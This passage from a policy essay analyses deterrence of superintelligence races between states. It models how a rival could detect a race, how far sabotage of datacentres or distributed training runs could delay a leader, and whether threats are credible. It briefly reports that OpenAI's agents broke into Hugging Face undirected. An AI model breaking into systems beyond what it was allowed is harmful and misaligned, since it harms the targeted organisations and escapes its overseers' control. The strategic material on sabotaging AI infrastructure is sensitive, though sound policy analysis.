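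Waiting has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival again starts with a 10% suspicion, and that d is 0.8 and f is 0.1. After one alarm, a race is 47% likely. A second, independent report would raise that probability to 88% if it also raised an alarm, or lower it to 16% if it was reassuring. A rival with time for two reports would make far fewer mistakes than one that had to act on a single report.

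The improvement is smaller if both reports depend on the same evidence. For example, satellite images and shipping records might both show that China was collecting chips, and both would be misleading if the chips were for a cloud service. A second report from a source inside the company would be more useful, but it would probably take longer to obtain. The rival may have time to get one if a recursion takes a year, but if it takes only a few weeks, the rival must choose between attacking on weak evidence and doing nothing.

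## Whether sabotage would stop a project, including a distributed one

A rival that detects a race in time must still be able to stop it. In the minimal game, sabotage stops the project with probability s and otherwise has no effect. Real sabotage would usually delay a project by anything from a few days to several years, so s depends on how long the delay has to be.

### When a delay is long enough

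Sabotage alone is unlikely to end a superintelligence project for good. It can wreck hardware or corrupt a model, but the developers would still know how they built the model, and a determined government could pay for new hardware. Delaney therefore counts attacks as successful if they set the American project back by at least six months.

Whether a six-month delay is enough depends on how far ahead the leader is. The rival loses D only if the leader gets far enough ahead to dominate it. If the delay lasts at least as long as the lead, the rival can catch up and avoid that loss, even if the leader later completes its project.

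Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 ranged from six to nine months. Suppose sabotage could delay the project by up to 12 months, with every length of delay equally likely. The delay would exceed a six-month lead half the time, so s would be 0.5, above the 0.4 that the baseline game requires. Against a nine-month lead, s would be 0.25 and the threat would fail. The threat stops working once the lead exceeds about seven months.

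Faster research does not necessarily lengthen the delay that the rival needs to catch up. In the earlier example, the leader automates its research six months before its rival and then progresses at ten times the old pace. If sabotage halts the leader on the day it automates, the rival needs six months to reach the same point. If sabotage comes three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then needs three months to automate its own research and three more, at the same tenfold pace, to cover that ground, so the total is still six months.

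This works only if the rival's automated research is as fast as the leader's. The United States has much more computing power than China, so a Chinese recursion would probably be slower. In that case, China would have to do more damage the longer it waited for better evidence. If its recursion ran at five times the old pace instead of ten, China would have to delay the American project by six months if it struck on the first day, nine months if it struck three months later, and a year if it struck after six months.

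If one attack gains too little time, the rival can try again. Suppose each attack has a 70% chance of gaining two months, and the rival gives up after a failure. The rival needs three successes in a row to cancel a six-month lead, and the probability of that is 0.34. The campaign would prevent an expected loss of 3.4 and require 2.2 attacks on average, so it would be worth it only if each attack cost the rival less than about 1.6. In the baseline game, an attack costs 3.5.

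The rival must also keep its own project running in the meantime. If the leader retaliates and delays the rival equally, the gap stays the same and both sides progress more slowly, as in the exercises Abecassis describes.

### Why projects are vulnerable

The first argument for a high s is that frontier AI depends on very large datacentres, which were not designed for war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The damage disrupted financial and other services across the region. Dennis Murphy of the Georgia Institute of Technology describes commercial datacentres as large, relatively fragile and without air defences of their own. He suggests that Iran may have chosen these simply because it could hit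 them.

The strikes are good evidence that a state at war will attack commercial datacentres and can damage them with fairly cheap weapons. They are weaker evidence about s, because Iran was attacking cloud services in nearby countries, not trying to hold back an AI project on the territory of a great power. Many customers lost service, but an AI developer with other sites might have lost only part of its computing power.

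A developer without other sites would lose far more than its lead. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of large datacentres, and reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years. That is two to four times as long as the American lead.

Replacing the chips could take even longer if the rival blocked the supply, as Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could. A blockade alone would do little to stop a race that was nearly over, because the leader could keep using the chips it had already installed. But if the rival also attacked those chips, the blockade could make a short delay long enough to be decisive.

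The leader could try to protect its project by building underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that underground datacentres take three to five times longer to build. If an ordinary site takes two years, an underground one would take roughly six to ten. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a leader that started building in late 2026 would probably finish too late to protect its project.

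More generally, as Delaney notes, protecting a project might give China time to catch up. This is convincing for strict security rules, which slow researchers down, but less so for construction, since the leader could keep its existing datacentres running while it built better-protected ones.

### Why an attack may gain little time

An attack on software may be quick to undo. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, and Abecassis points out that they also track its performance closely. If they notice corruption, they can return to the last good copy, losing the work done since then and the time spent looking for the cause. To gain six months this way, a saboteur would have to hide the damage for most of that time from developers who were watching for this sort of problem.

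Abecassis doubts that cyberattacks on hardware would do much better. He writes that even the successful Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware may be harder to attack on a large scale, because it comes in different designs and belongs to different organisations. He also expects defenders to notice an attack before it spreads very far and limit the damage by something as simple as switching off the power.

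Losing 11% of its computing power would not be enough to stop a project. If computing power sets the project's pace, a year's work would take about six weeks longer. To add six months, an attack would have to remove a third of the computing power and keep it out of use. To add nine months, it would have to remove 43%.

Stuxnet is only one case, and it attacked a different kind of machine, so the 11% is not a forecast for AI. Covert saboteurs also have reason to limit the damage they do, to stay hidden. A saboteur that no longer cared about secrecy might do more damage, but would run a greater risk of retaliation.

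Delaney suggests that sabotage could also work by making the United States distrust its own AI models. China might hide malicious code in them, or claim that it had. The United States might then be reluctant to use them for military tasks, which it would have to do to turn its lead in AI into dominance. This would help China even if it did not delay training. But China could easily make the claim falsely, so American officials would have little reason to believe it without evidence.

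Physical attacks do more lasting damage, but there may be too many targets to hit. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could also move their training elsewhere.

The distribution of AI chips supports both points. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest datacentres each had computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, and that the world total was equal to 15.7 million. Each of these datacentres therefore held less than 2% of the total.

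Mazarr's figure of hundreds is probably too high for sabotage aimed at one project, though. The rival has to disable only enough computing power to cancel the project's lead, and a company may have only a few sites large enough to matter. The figure becomes more realistic if the leader's government can order other companies to lend their datacentres to the project. The number of sites the rival must attack then depends on how quickly the leader could take over those datacentres.

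### The arithmetic of dispersal

A leader can also spread a project over several sites in advance. How much this helps depends on whether the sites can work without each other.

Suppose first that any one site could finish the job in time. The rival then has to disable all of them. If it can disable each site with probability p, and success at one site has no effect on the others, its chance of disabling all n sites is:

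s = pⁿ

With p at 0.9, s is 0.9 for one site, 0.59 for five and 0.39 for nine, which is just under the 0.4 that the baseline game requires. If the rival could disable each site with a probability of 0.7, three sites would be enough to make the threat fail. With a probability of 0.99, it would take 92 sites.

The result reverses if the project needs every site. The rival then has to disable only one, and its chance of doing so is:

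s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is only 0.3, s is 0.51 for two sites and 0.83 for five. Adding sites makes such a project easier to sabotage.

Most projects would fall between these extremes, because losing some sites would slow the work without ending it. Suppose the leader's project would take one year at nine equal sites, and the leader is six months ahead. If an early attack permanently disables three sites, the other six need 18 months and the lead is gone. If it disables only two, the other seven finish in a little over 15 months and the leader still wins.

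The table shows the rival's chance of success against nine sites, depending on how many the leader needs.

| Sites the leader needs | Sites the rival must disable | s if p = 0.9 | s if p = 0.5 | s if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.39 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| 7 | 3 | above 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.92 |

A leader that needs seven of its nine sites gets little protection from dispersal. The rival can deter it with attacks that have a 25% chance of success at each site, but would need a success rate of just over 90% if any one site could complete the project. Critics who say that distributed projects are hard to stop usually have the top row of the table in mind, but a leader in a close race may be nearer to the third row because it needs most of its computing power.

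Spare capacity makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose the leader has 18 sites but needs only nine to keep to its schedule and seven to stay ahead. The rival must now disable 12. With p at 0.5, s falls from 0.91 to 0.12. Datacentres that normally serve customers could provide this reserve, since they can switch to research quickly. The leader would lose the income from those customers, but a government that believed it was in a race for dominance would probably accept that.

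These calculations also assume that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently, but sites that share software or suppliers may share a weakness. If there is a 50% chance that one flaw would disable every site, s is at least 0.5 no matter how many sites the leader builds. Abecassis expects a mixture of hardware and operators, which would make a shared flaw less likely.

Delaney notes that nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. Distributing a project within one country would do little to protect it from such an attack, but the rival would have to start a nuclear war by launching it.

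### Training runs and research agents

Large training runs have traditionally resembled the project that needs every site. Each chip processes part of a batch of data, then the chips combine their results and update the model before any of them starts on the next batch. If one part fails, the rest have to wait.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a distributed training run that could use 23 sites in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest American power plant. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them, and they would synchronize after every batch, roughly every five seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

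If a rival had a 5% chance of disabling each of the 23 sites, it would have a 69% chance of disabling at least one and interrupting the run. But the operators could reconfigure the system and continue with 22 sites, which would add less than five days to a 100-day run. The formula for a project that needs every site therefore gives the chance of a pause, which is the chance of stopping the project only if the operators cannot work around the missing site.

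Newer training methods avoid most of the pause as well. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Early versions made every site wait for the exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their system, developed at Google, a central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. A group that has failed can later copy the current model from another group and rejoin.

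In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed somewhere every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips. A model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored almost the same on standard tests under either method.

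These were random failures of individual chips, most of which soon worked again, whereas an attack might take whole sites offline for months. The experiments show that training can continue after such a loss, but it would take longer because the remaining sites would have less computing power. For a leader in a hurry, how much computing power survives matters more than whether the run ever stops.

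The models were also small. The largest had 9 billion parameters, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, Epoch AI's comparison, had 2 trillion. Other work has narrowed that gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions, over fairly slow connections, matched the quality of training in one datacentre. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a similar method for models with more than 100 billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow. It would therefore be risky for a rival to assume that they will fail for frontier models.

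Splitting training across sites may still make it less efficient. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. With this penalty, a leader would need 18 months to do a year's work and would lose a six-month lead without being attacked. Douillard and colleagues used eight groups and found almost no difference in test scores, which suggests that newer methods have reduced the penalty. But small differences in scores can correspond to a larger loss of efficiency, so the penalty may not have disappeared.

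Companies already train some models at more than one site. Slides from ICML, a machine-learning conference, list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples and show a Google region whose datacentres are about 100 kilometres apart. Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

Companies usually spread a project across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to divide projects when no one place can supply enough power, which it thinks will happen above about 10 gigawatts. Each site would then use between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. This might make projects harder to sabotage even if no government intended it. And because the network costs so little, deliberately dispersing a project would be much easier for a government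 than burying one.

Training on thousands of small computers connected by the ordinary internet is further off. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models. That computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so these runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. For the next few years, a rival would face perhaps dozens of large sites that it could locate, rather than a project hidden in people's homes.

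AI research agents are easier to disperse than training runs. Thousands of copies of a model can work on separate problems without constant contact between datacentres. If the rival disables one site, the others continue, and the developers can start new copies wherever they have chips. Some parts of training can also be dispersed. In many current methods, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the results, and the attempts can take place almost anywhere. INTELLECT-2, a project in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, spread these attempts over more than 800 machines or groups of machines.

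An intelligence recursion would combine both kinds of work. The agents might run in many datacentres, but someone would have to train the new models they designed. If each generation needed a huge training run at a few sites, the rival could slow the recursion by attacking only those sites. Such attacks would be less effective if the agents found ways to improve existing models without a large run, or to make training easier to distribute. Wildeford and Delaney say that work on algorithms increasingly needs no particular location.

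MAIM's main red line may therefore be one of the harder activities to sabotage. A rival that waits until thousands of agents are doing the research has to disable most of the leader's computing power, while one that attacks an earlier training run may need to disable only a few sites. The earlier attack has a higher s, but the rival would have less evidence that the leader was racing.

### Whether AI helps the saboteur or the defender

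Stronger AI could make sabotage cheaper and more reliable. Sulmeyer's RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than governments hoped, with tactical effects that seldom changed the outcome of a conflict. The main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to ease.

Mazarr's argument that there are too many targets concerns strikes on hundreds of sites, which would require hundreds of successful weapons. AI agents might weaken this argument by letting a state prepare cyberattacks on just as many sites with a small staff. But more attackers would not solve the problem of reliability. If the leader could finish at any one of 100 sites, the rival would have to disable each with a probability above 0.99 for s, the probability that sabotage stops the project, to reach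 0.4. If the leader needed most of its sites, much less reliable attacks would be enough, and being able to attack them all at once would be a great advantage.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed that AI can break into a technology company without anyone directing it to. It supports the view that many AI companies remain easy to break into. But a break-in is only the first step in sabotage, and the attack did not test whether agents could halt a large project for months.

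AI also helps defenders. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI will improve monitoring so much that covert sabotage may become increasingly infeasible. A leader could use its own models to look for flaws in its software and detect unusual activity in its datacentres. Because it is ahead, its models would probably be better at this than its rival's. It would also know its own systems better than an intruder could.

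Good tools do not help if staff fail to act on the warnings, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Companies may also take longer to fix a weakness than an attacker takes to exploit it, especially if the fix interrupts a training run. AI could write and test fixes faster, but people would still have to trust it to change systems the whole project depends on.

Evidence available in late 2026 shows that saboteurs have an advantage in breaking in, but it does not show the same advantage in causing long delays. Saved copies and better monitoring limit the damage from software attacks, and AI may make recovery even faster. If each successful attack delayed the leader by two weeks, the rival would need 13 of them to cancel a six-month lead, and the leader would learn from each one. Attacks that destroy equipment cause longer delays but are also more likely to provoke retaliation.

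If the United States is ahead in AI, it may find sabotage easier than China would, because it could attack with better tools than China has for defence, and its own projects would be better defended. China probably has the advantage in detection, though, so it might see an American race clearly but be unable to delay it for long enough. The United States might be able to stop a Chinese race but fail to notice it.

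## Whether the threat would be believed and obeyed

A rival that can detect and stop a race may still choose not to stop it. Deterrence also requires the leader to expect an attack, and the loss from an attack must outweigh what the leader hopes to win. The leader can misjudge whether the rival is willing to attack. It may race and be attacked because it doubted a real threat, or refrain from racing because it believed a bluff.

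In the minimal game, the leader knows what the rival will do. Suppose instead that the leader thinks a race would bring an attack with probability b. From its point of view, the chance that sabotage stops the race is then b times s, and it refrains if:

bs ≥ (G − r) / (G + k)

With the baseline numbers, b must be at least 0.57, so a leader that sees even odds of an attack will race.

### Whether the rival would dare to attack

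*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether world leaders would actually carry out aggressive sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, mainly because the country leading in AI can threaten to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which, by their account, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

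Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by citing much the same American threat. But if that threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American datacentres.

In the baseline game, sabotage spares the rival an expected loss of 7 but imposes a loss of 3.5, for a net gain of 3.5. The leader can therefore deter sabotage by adding more than 3.5 in expected losses from retaliation. If the rival would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, any probability of war above 0.35% is enough. A retaliatory cyberattack that inflicted a loss of 3 would not be enough even if it were certain.

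Karl Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues supports this distinction. He thinks nuclear weapons may do much to discourage large attacks on American AI infrastructure, because states take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and nobody can be sure beforehand where that threshold lies. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects in return may not deter it either, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its projects to destroy more valuable ones belonging to its rival. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is even harder to deter, although attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

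Retaliation is therefore a strong objection to threats of missile strikes and a weaker one to threats of covert sabotage. This difference helps MAIM only if covert sabotage can delay development long enough, which is doubtful when developers can restore a saved copy of their model.

The leader could make retaliation look more likely. Wildeford and Delaney mention committing in advance to massive retaliation. The defender of MAIM who commented beneath their essay calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilian populations, the opposite of the proposal's advice to build datacentres far from cities. But the leader's threat also has a credibility problem, because retaliation would not restore the sabotaged project and might provoke another attack. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed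 to carry out explicit threats over the past decade.

A rival that fears for its survival may attack despite the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, and that they would be especially likely to do so if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. In the game, if D is 100, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 70, so the nuclear war in the earlier example would have to be almost 7% likely to deter the rival. But Chinese leaders might have only disputed reports of a recursion, whereas President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles in Cuba. According to the same paper, policymakers without concrete evidence would probably dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely.

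China might also have a better option than sabotage. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach advanced AI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage research that China hoped to copy, so c would include the value of what it could no longer steal.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it is much less able to compete in AI. A second possible attacker could make the threat more believable. If the leader saw a 40% chance of a Chinese attack and, independently, a 30% chance of an equally effective Russian one, the chance of at least one attack would be 58%, just enough to deter the leader in the baseline game. But each country might leave the danger of attacking to the other, which would make both less likely to attack.

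Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on datacentres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but by the time governments accepted it, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had built large arsenals. A commenter on Delaney's essay gives an example of norms that held. The mathematician John von Neumann advised the United States to bomb the Soviet Union before it became more dangerous, but the government did not. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, norms about sabotage would have to change much faster than norms about nuclear weapons did.

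Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. They expect even the leader's allies to worry about a recursion, because they too would be in danger if the leader lost control of the AI.

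The answer affects c, since a saboteur that other countries regard as defending itself would face fewer sanctions and less support for retaliation. Mueller notes in his 2025 chapter that under international law a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not, and that most maiming attacks would be preventive.

### Whether the leader would believe it

Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so American leaders might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. He thinks China could prove it is serious by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. Abecassis, who criticizes much of the proposal, agrees that small steps might help a state show its determination.

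A small attack is convincing only if a bluffing rival would be much less likely to make it than a determined one. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival is determined to stop a race. A determined rival would make a small attack 90% of the time and a bluffing one 40% of the time. After such an attack, the leader should raise its estimate to 60%, which is enough to deter it from racing in the baseline game. If a bluffing rival would make the same attack 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 43%, and the leader keeps racing.

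Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, so a government might well launch one without being willing to do anything more dangerous. An attack that the rival openly admitted to would be better evidence of its resolve, but the leader would then know whom to punish.

The middle of the escalation ladder may be hard to use as well. Delaney's examples of actions short of missile strikes include assassinating leading AI researchers and hiring criminals to cut a datacentre's cables. Conventional missile strikes are higher on the ladder, but China does not seem able to hit the United States with long-range missiles in a way that Americans would know to be non-nuclear. China would therefore have reason to hesitate before launching them, and American leaders would know this.

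A public threat is more believable than a private one because backing down from it is politically damaging, but it is also harder to obey. Wildeford and Delaney warn that Americans might see negotiating under a Chinese threat as weakness or giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests the US government could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. Americans would accept this explanation more easily if China had made its threat in private.

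### Whether the loss would be large enough

The objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from the RAND commentary applies even if the leader fully believes the threat. If halting an AI programme is about as bad for the leader as having it sabotaged, the required s is 1.

Under most forms of MAIM, a leader would lose more by being attacked than by giving up racing. A leader that gives up racing can keep its datacentres, researchers and customers, and it could speed up again if the rival cheated. A leader whose datacentres have been bombed might need almost two years to build new ones. The objection that the two losses are equal is more convincing for software attacks, which leave the hardware intact, and for a leader that sees little value in AI unless it comes first.

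A rival may be willing to carry out only the attacks that do too little damage to deter the leader. The table lists separate illustrative values for each kind of attack. In every case, G and D are 10, r is 2, and the leader fully believes the threat.

| Attack | s | c | k | Would the rival do it? | Required s | Would it deter the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of software | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | 0.8 | No |
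| Open cyberattack on datacentres | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Yes | 0.62 | No |
| Missile strikes on datacentres | 0.8 | 9 | 15 | No | 0.32 | Yes |
| Wider war | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | No | 0.11 | Yes |

With these numbers, no attack meets both conditions. But a fairly small change in D, from 10 to 12, would make the rival willing to carry out missile strikes, and the threat would then deter the leader. MAIM needs only one kind of attack that is both believable and damaging enough, but whether one exists depends on quantities that neither government can measure well.

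For similar reasons, Abecassis expects MAIM to need broader punishment as well as denial. He notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment. MAIM would lose this advantage if it had to rely on punishment.

Limited sabotage might still deter the leader because it could escalate to war. When k = 0 and s = 0.7, the leader's payoff is 3 from racing under attack and 2 from refraining. If each attack also carries a 2% risk of a war in which each side would lose 100, the payoff from racing falls to 1, so the leader refrains. The rival's expected loss from attacking rises from 3.5 to 5.5, which is still less than the loss of 7 that sabotage prevents. The threat works when the risk of war is between 1% and 3.5%, because the leader would race at a lower risk and the rival would not attack at a higher one. No government could judge the risk that precisely, and the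 leader could increase it by promising retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the leader kept racing, and they grant only for the sake of argument that the threat might fail to deter. But they do not directly dispute RAND's comparison of the two losses, and the response they expect to restrain the leader includes increasingly severe sabotage. Their position is close to Abecassis's view that delaying a project is not enough by itself. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether states can threaten more severe attacks without losing control of the conflict.

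The best part of the reply is that the threat could steer the leader towards safer methods. Suppose a recursion is worth 10 to the leader and a safer approach, which the rival would leave alone, is worth 6. The safer approach then counts as permitted development, so r is 6. Even with k = 0, the required s is only 0.4. But the rival would leave the safer approach alone only if it removed most of the danger. An approach that greatly reduced the risk of losing control of the AI might still end with the leader alone possessing superintelligence, so it would also have to be slow enough for the rival to keep up.

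Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, less convincingly, that a leading state confirms it is belligerent if it hardens its project, refuses to negotiate and ignores smaller attacks. But any state would want to protect its datacentres after repeated attacks, whether or not it was racing. Its refusal to negotiate would be better evidence of its intentions.

### What the leader gets for obeying

Besides making threats, the rival can make refraining more attractive than racing by increasing r, the value of the development it permits. Abecassis suggests combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share the benefits of AI. Mueller lists joint projects and technology exchange among the ways to discourage preventive attacks, and says such rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A leader that received all its benefits at once could take them and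 race. But sharing technology may also improve the recipient's ability to attack.

The most important promise the rival can make is not to attack a leader that obeys. Suppose the leader is certain that racing would bring an attack but thinks it might be attacked even if it refrains. In the baseline game, its average payoff is −6.4 if its permitted work is attacked, compared with −4 if it races and is attacked. It refrains as long as it thinks the chance of being attacked anyway is below 71%. If s were only 0.5, that limit would fall to 33%, so assurances matter most when the threat itself is weak.

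The rival must also slow its own project, or the leader would give up its lead for nothing. Delaney expects China to agree, because Chinese leaders who feared superintelligence enough to risk sabotage would probably accept limits on their own AI in return for an American slowdown. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while continuing to race.

Private companies do most of the AI work in the United States, so the government would have to restrain them as well as hold back itself. Abecassis warns that the government might let them continue for fear that any intervention would end the country's chance of winning. In the game, the leader can simply choose to refrain, but in practice this might require new laws and a fight with powerful companies.

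American promises about conduct after victory lower D and so weaken MAIM's threat. They are also hard to make binding, since international pressure would not constrain a victorious United States.

One possible exception is AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Delaney adds that such AI would also have to block the creation of any new AI without the same rule. This requirement would make the promise binding, since the government could otherwise train a replacement. But a government might refuse it because its own AI would have to resist its orders. China would also need a way to check that the AI had the rule and that the rule worked as described.

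Delaney gives another reason why the United States might leave China alone after winning. A decisive advantage would let it defeat China, but a confrontation could still divert resources from rapid economic growth, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons could destroy American cities. On the other hand, China might eventually catch up in AI, which would give the United States a reason to weaken it while the advantage lasted.

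Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if China were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and exploit it. They think reassurance is more promising if China remains uncertain, which they consider the more realistic case. In the earlier example based on their model, China attacks if it thinks the probability of American aggression is at least 50%. A promise that lowered its estimate from 55% to 45% would prevent an attack, but one that lowered it from 95% to 85% would not.

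### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's three premises combine many of these uncertainties. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks cause a delay of at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down, which gives about 25%. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or China is no longer a great power. He describes the 25% as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes that delay. By his numbers, the chance that China expects disempowerment and causes the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the 25% is the chance that both happen and the United States then backs down.

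| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these estimates, once China's attacks have caused the delay, there is a 60% chance that China gets its way and a 40% chance that the conflict continues. The overall chance of a six-month delay may be higher than the estimated 42%, because China might sabotage American projects for reasons other than fear of disempowerment.

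Delaney's calculation does not require the premises to be independent, though he says he treats them as largely so. Multiplying the probabilities is correct however closely the premises are related, as long as each probability assumes that the previous premises are true. The final 60%, for example, should reflect how American leaders would behave after Chinese attacks had already delayed them by six months, when they would have good evidence that China was serious.

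The result is sensitive to the inputs. If all three probabilities were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 15%, and if they were 10 points higher, it would be 39%. Delaney's estimates are rough personal judgments, so any figure in that range would be hard to rule out.

Some of his readers thought his estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. One doubted that senior Chinese officials would become confident enough in such an outlandish danger to start a war over it, especially if Chinese technology companies kept assuring them that they were close behind. Lowering the chance that China expects disempowerment from 70% to 30% would reduce the product to 11%.

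The reader who mentioned von Neumann put the chance that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI at 90%, the chance that it would use milder methods such as cyberattacks at 95%, and the chance that the United States would back down at 70%. Multiplied together, these give 60%, but the reader was estimating whether China would try sabotage, not whether the sabotage would cause a six-month delay. For direct strikes, the reader lowered the 95% to 20%, which gives 13% if the other two figures stay the same, although the reader gave 17%. The reader expected persistent, low-level sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most, without either country agreeing to slow down.

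## Whether a crisis would reward striking first

A threat of sabotage can deter an AI race and still make war more likely. Under MAIM, both states can threaten sabotage, so in a crisis each has to worry about being attacked as well as about the other's AI project. Crisis stability means neither side gains by striking first when tension is high.

Most maiming attacks would be preventive, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from becoming stronger later. But a state that believed its rival was about to launch such an attack could respond with a pre-emptive one. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in 1967, when Egyptian troops were gathering near the border.

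The state that is ahead may also want to strike. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. The minimal game excludes this possibility because only the rival can attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

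In the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described the danger for nuclear weapons. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would gladly let him, but either may shoot because he fears that the other will, or because he thinks the other is afraid of him. A temptation to strike first that is too weak to cause an attack by itself might grow as each side takes the other's fear into account. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who understood their predicament.

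A small game shows when a crisis could reward striking first. Two states each choose whether to wait or to sabotage the other's AI project, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −8 |
| Strike | −2 | −5 |

If a state thinks the other will strike with probability q, its average payoff is −8q from waiting and −2 − 3q from striking. Waiting is better as long as q is below 0.4. It is an equilibrium for both states to wait, and also for both to strike, since a state that expects an attack would rather lose 5 by striking than 8 by waiting.

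The game changes if a state that waits also expects to lose something from the other's progress in AI. Call that expected loss L. Waiting is then better only if:

q < (2 − L)/5

At L = 1, a state should strike if it sees a 20% chance of being attacked. At L = 3, it should strike whatever the other side does. Both states then strike and lose 5 each, although they would have lost only 3 each if both had waited.

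This connects preventive and pre-emptive motives. Suppose, as in the baseline of the minimal game, that sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 7 if the other state were really racing. For a state that thinks a race is 20% likely, L is 1.4. That suspicion alone does not justify an attack, which would lower the state's payoff by 2. But the state should strike if it also thinks there is a 12% chance that the other side will strike.

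Schelling's multiplier appears when governments don't know how frightened the other side is. Suppose each government could be any of the four types below, and each knows how likely the other is to be each type.

| Loss the government expects if it waits (L) | Probability of this type | It strikes if it thinks an attack is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 25% |
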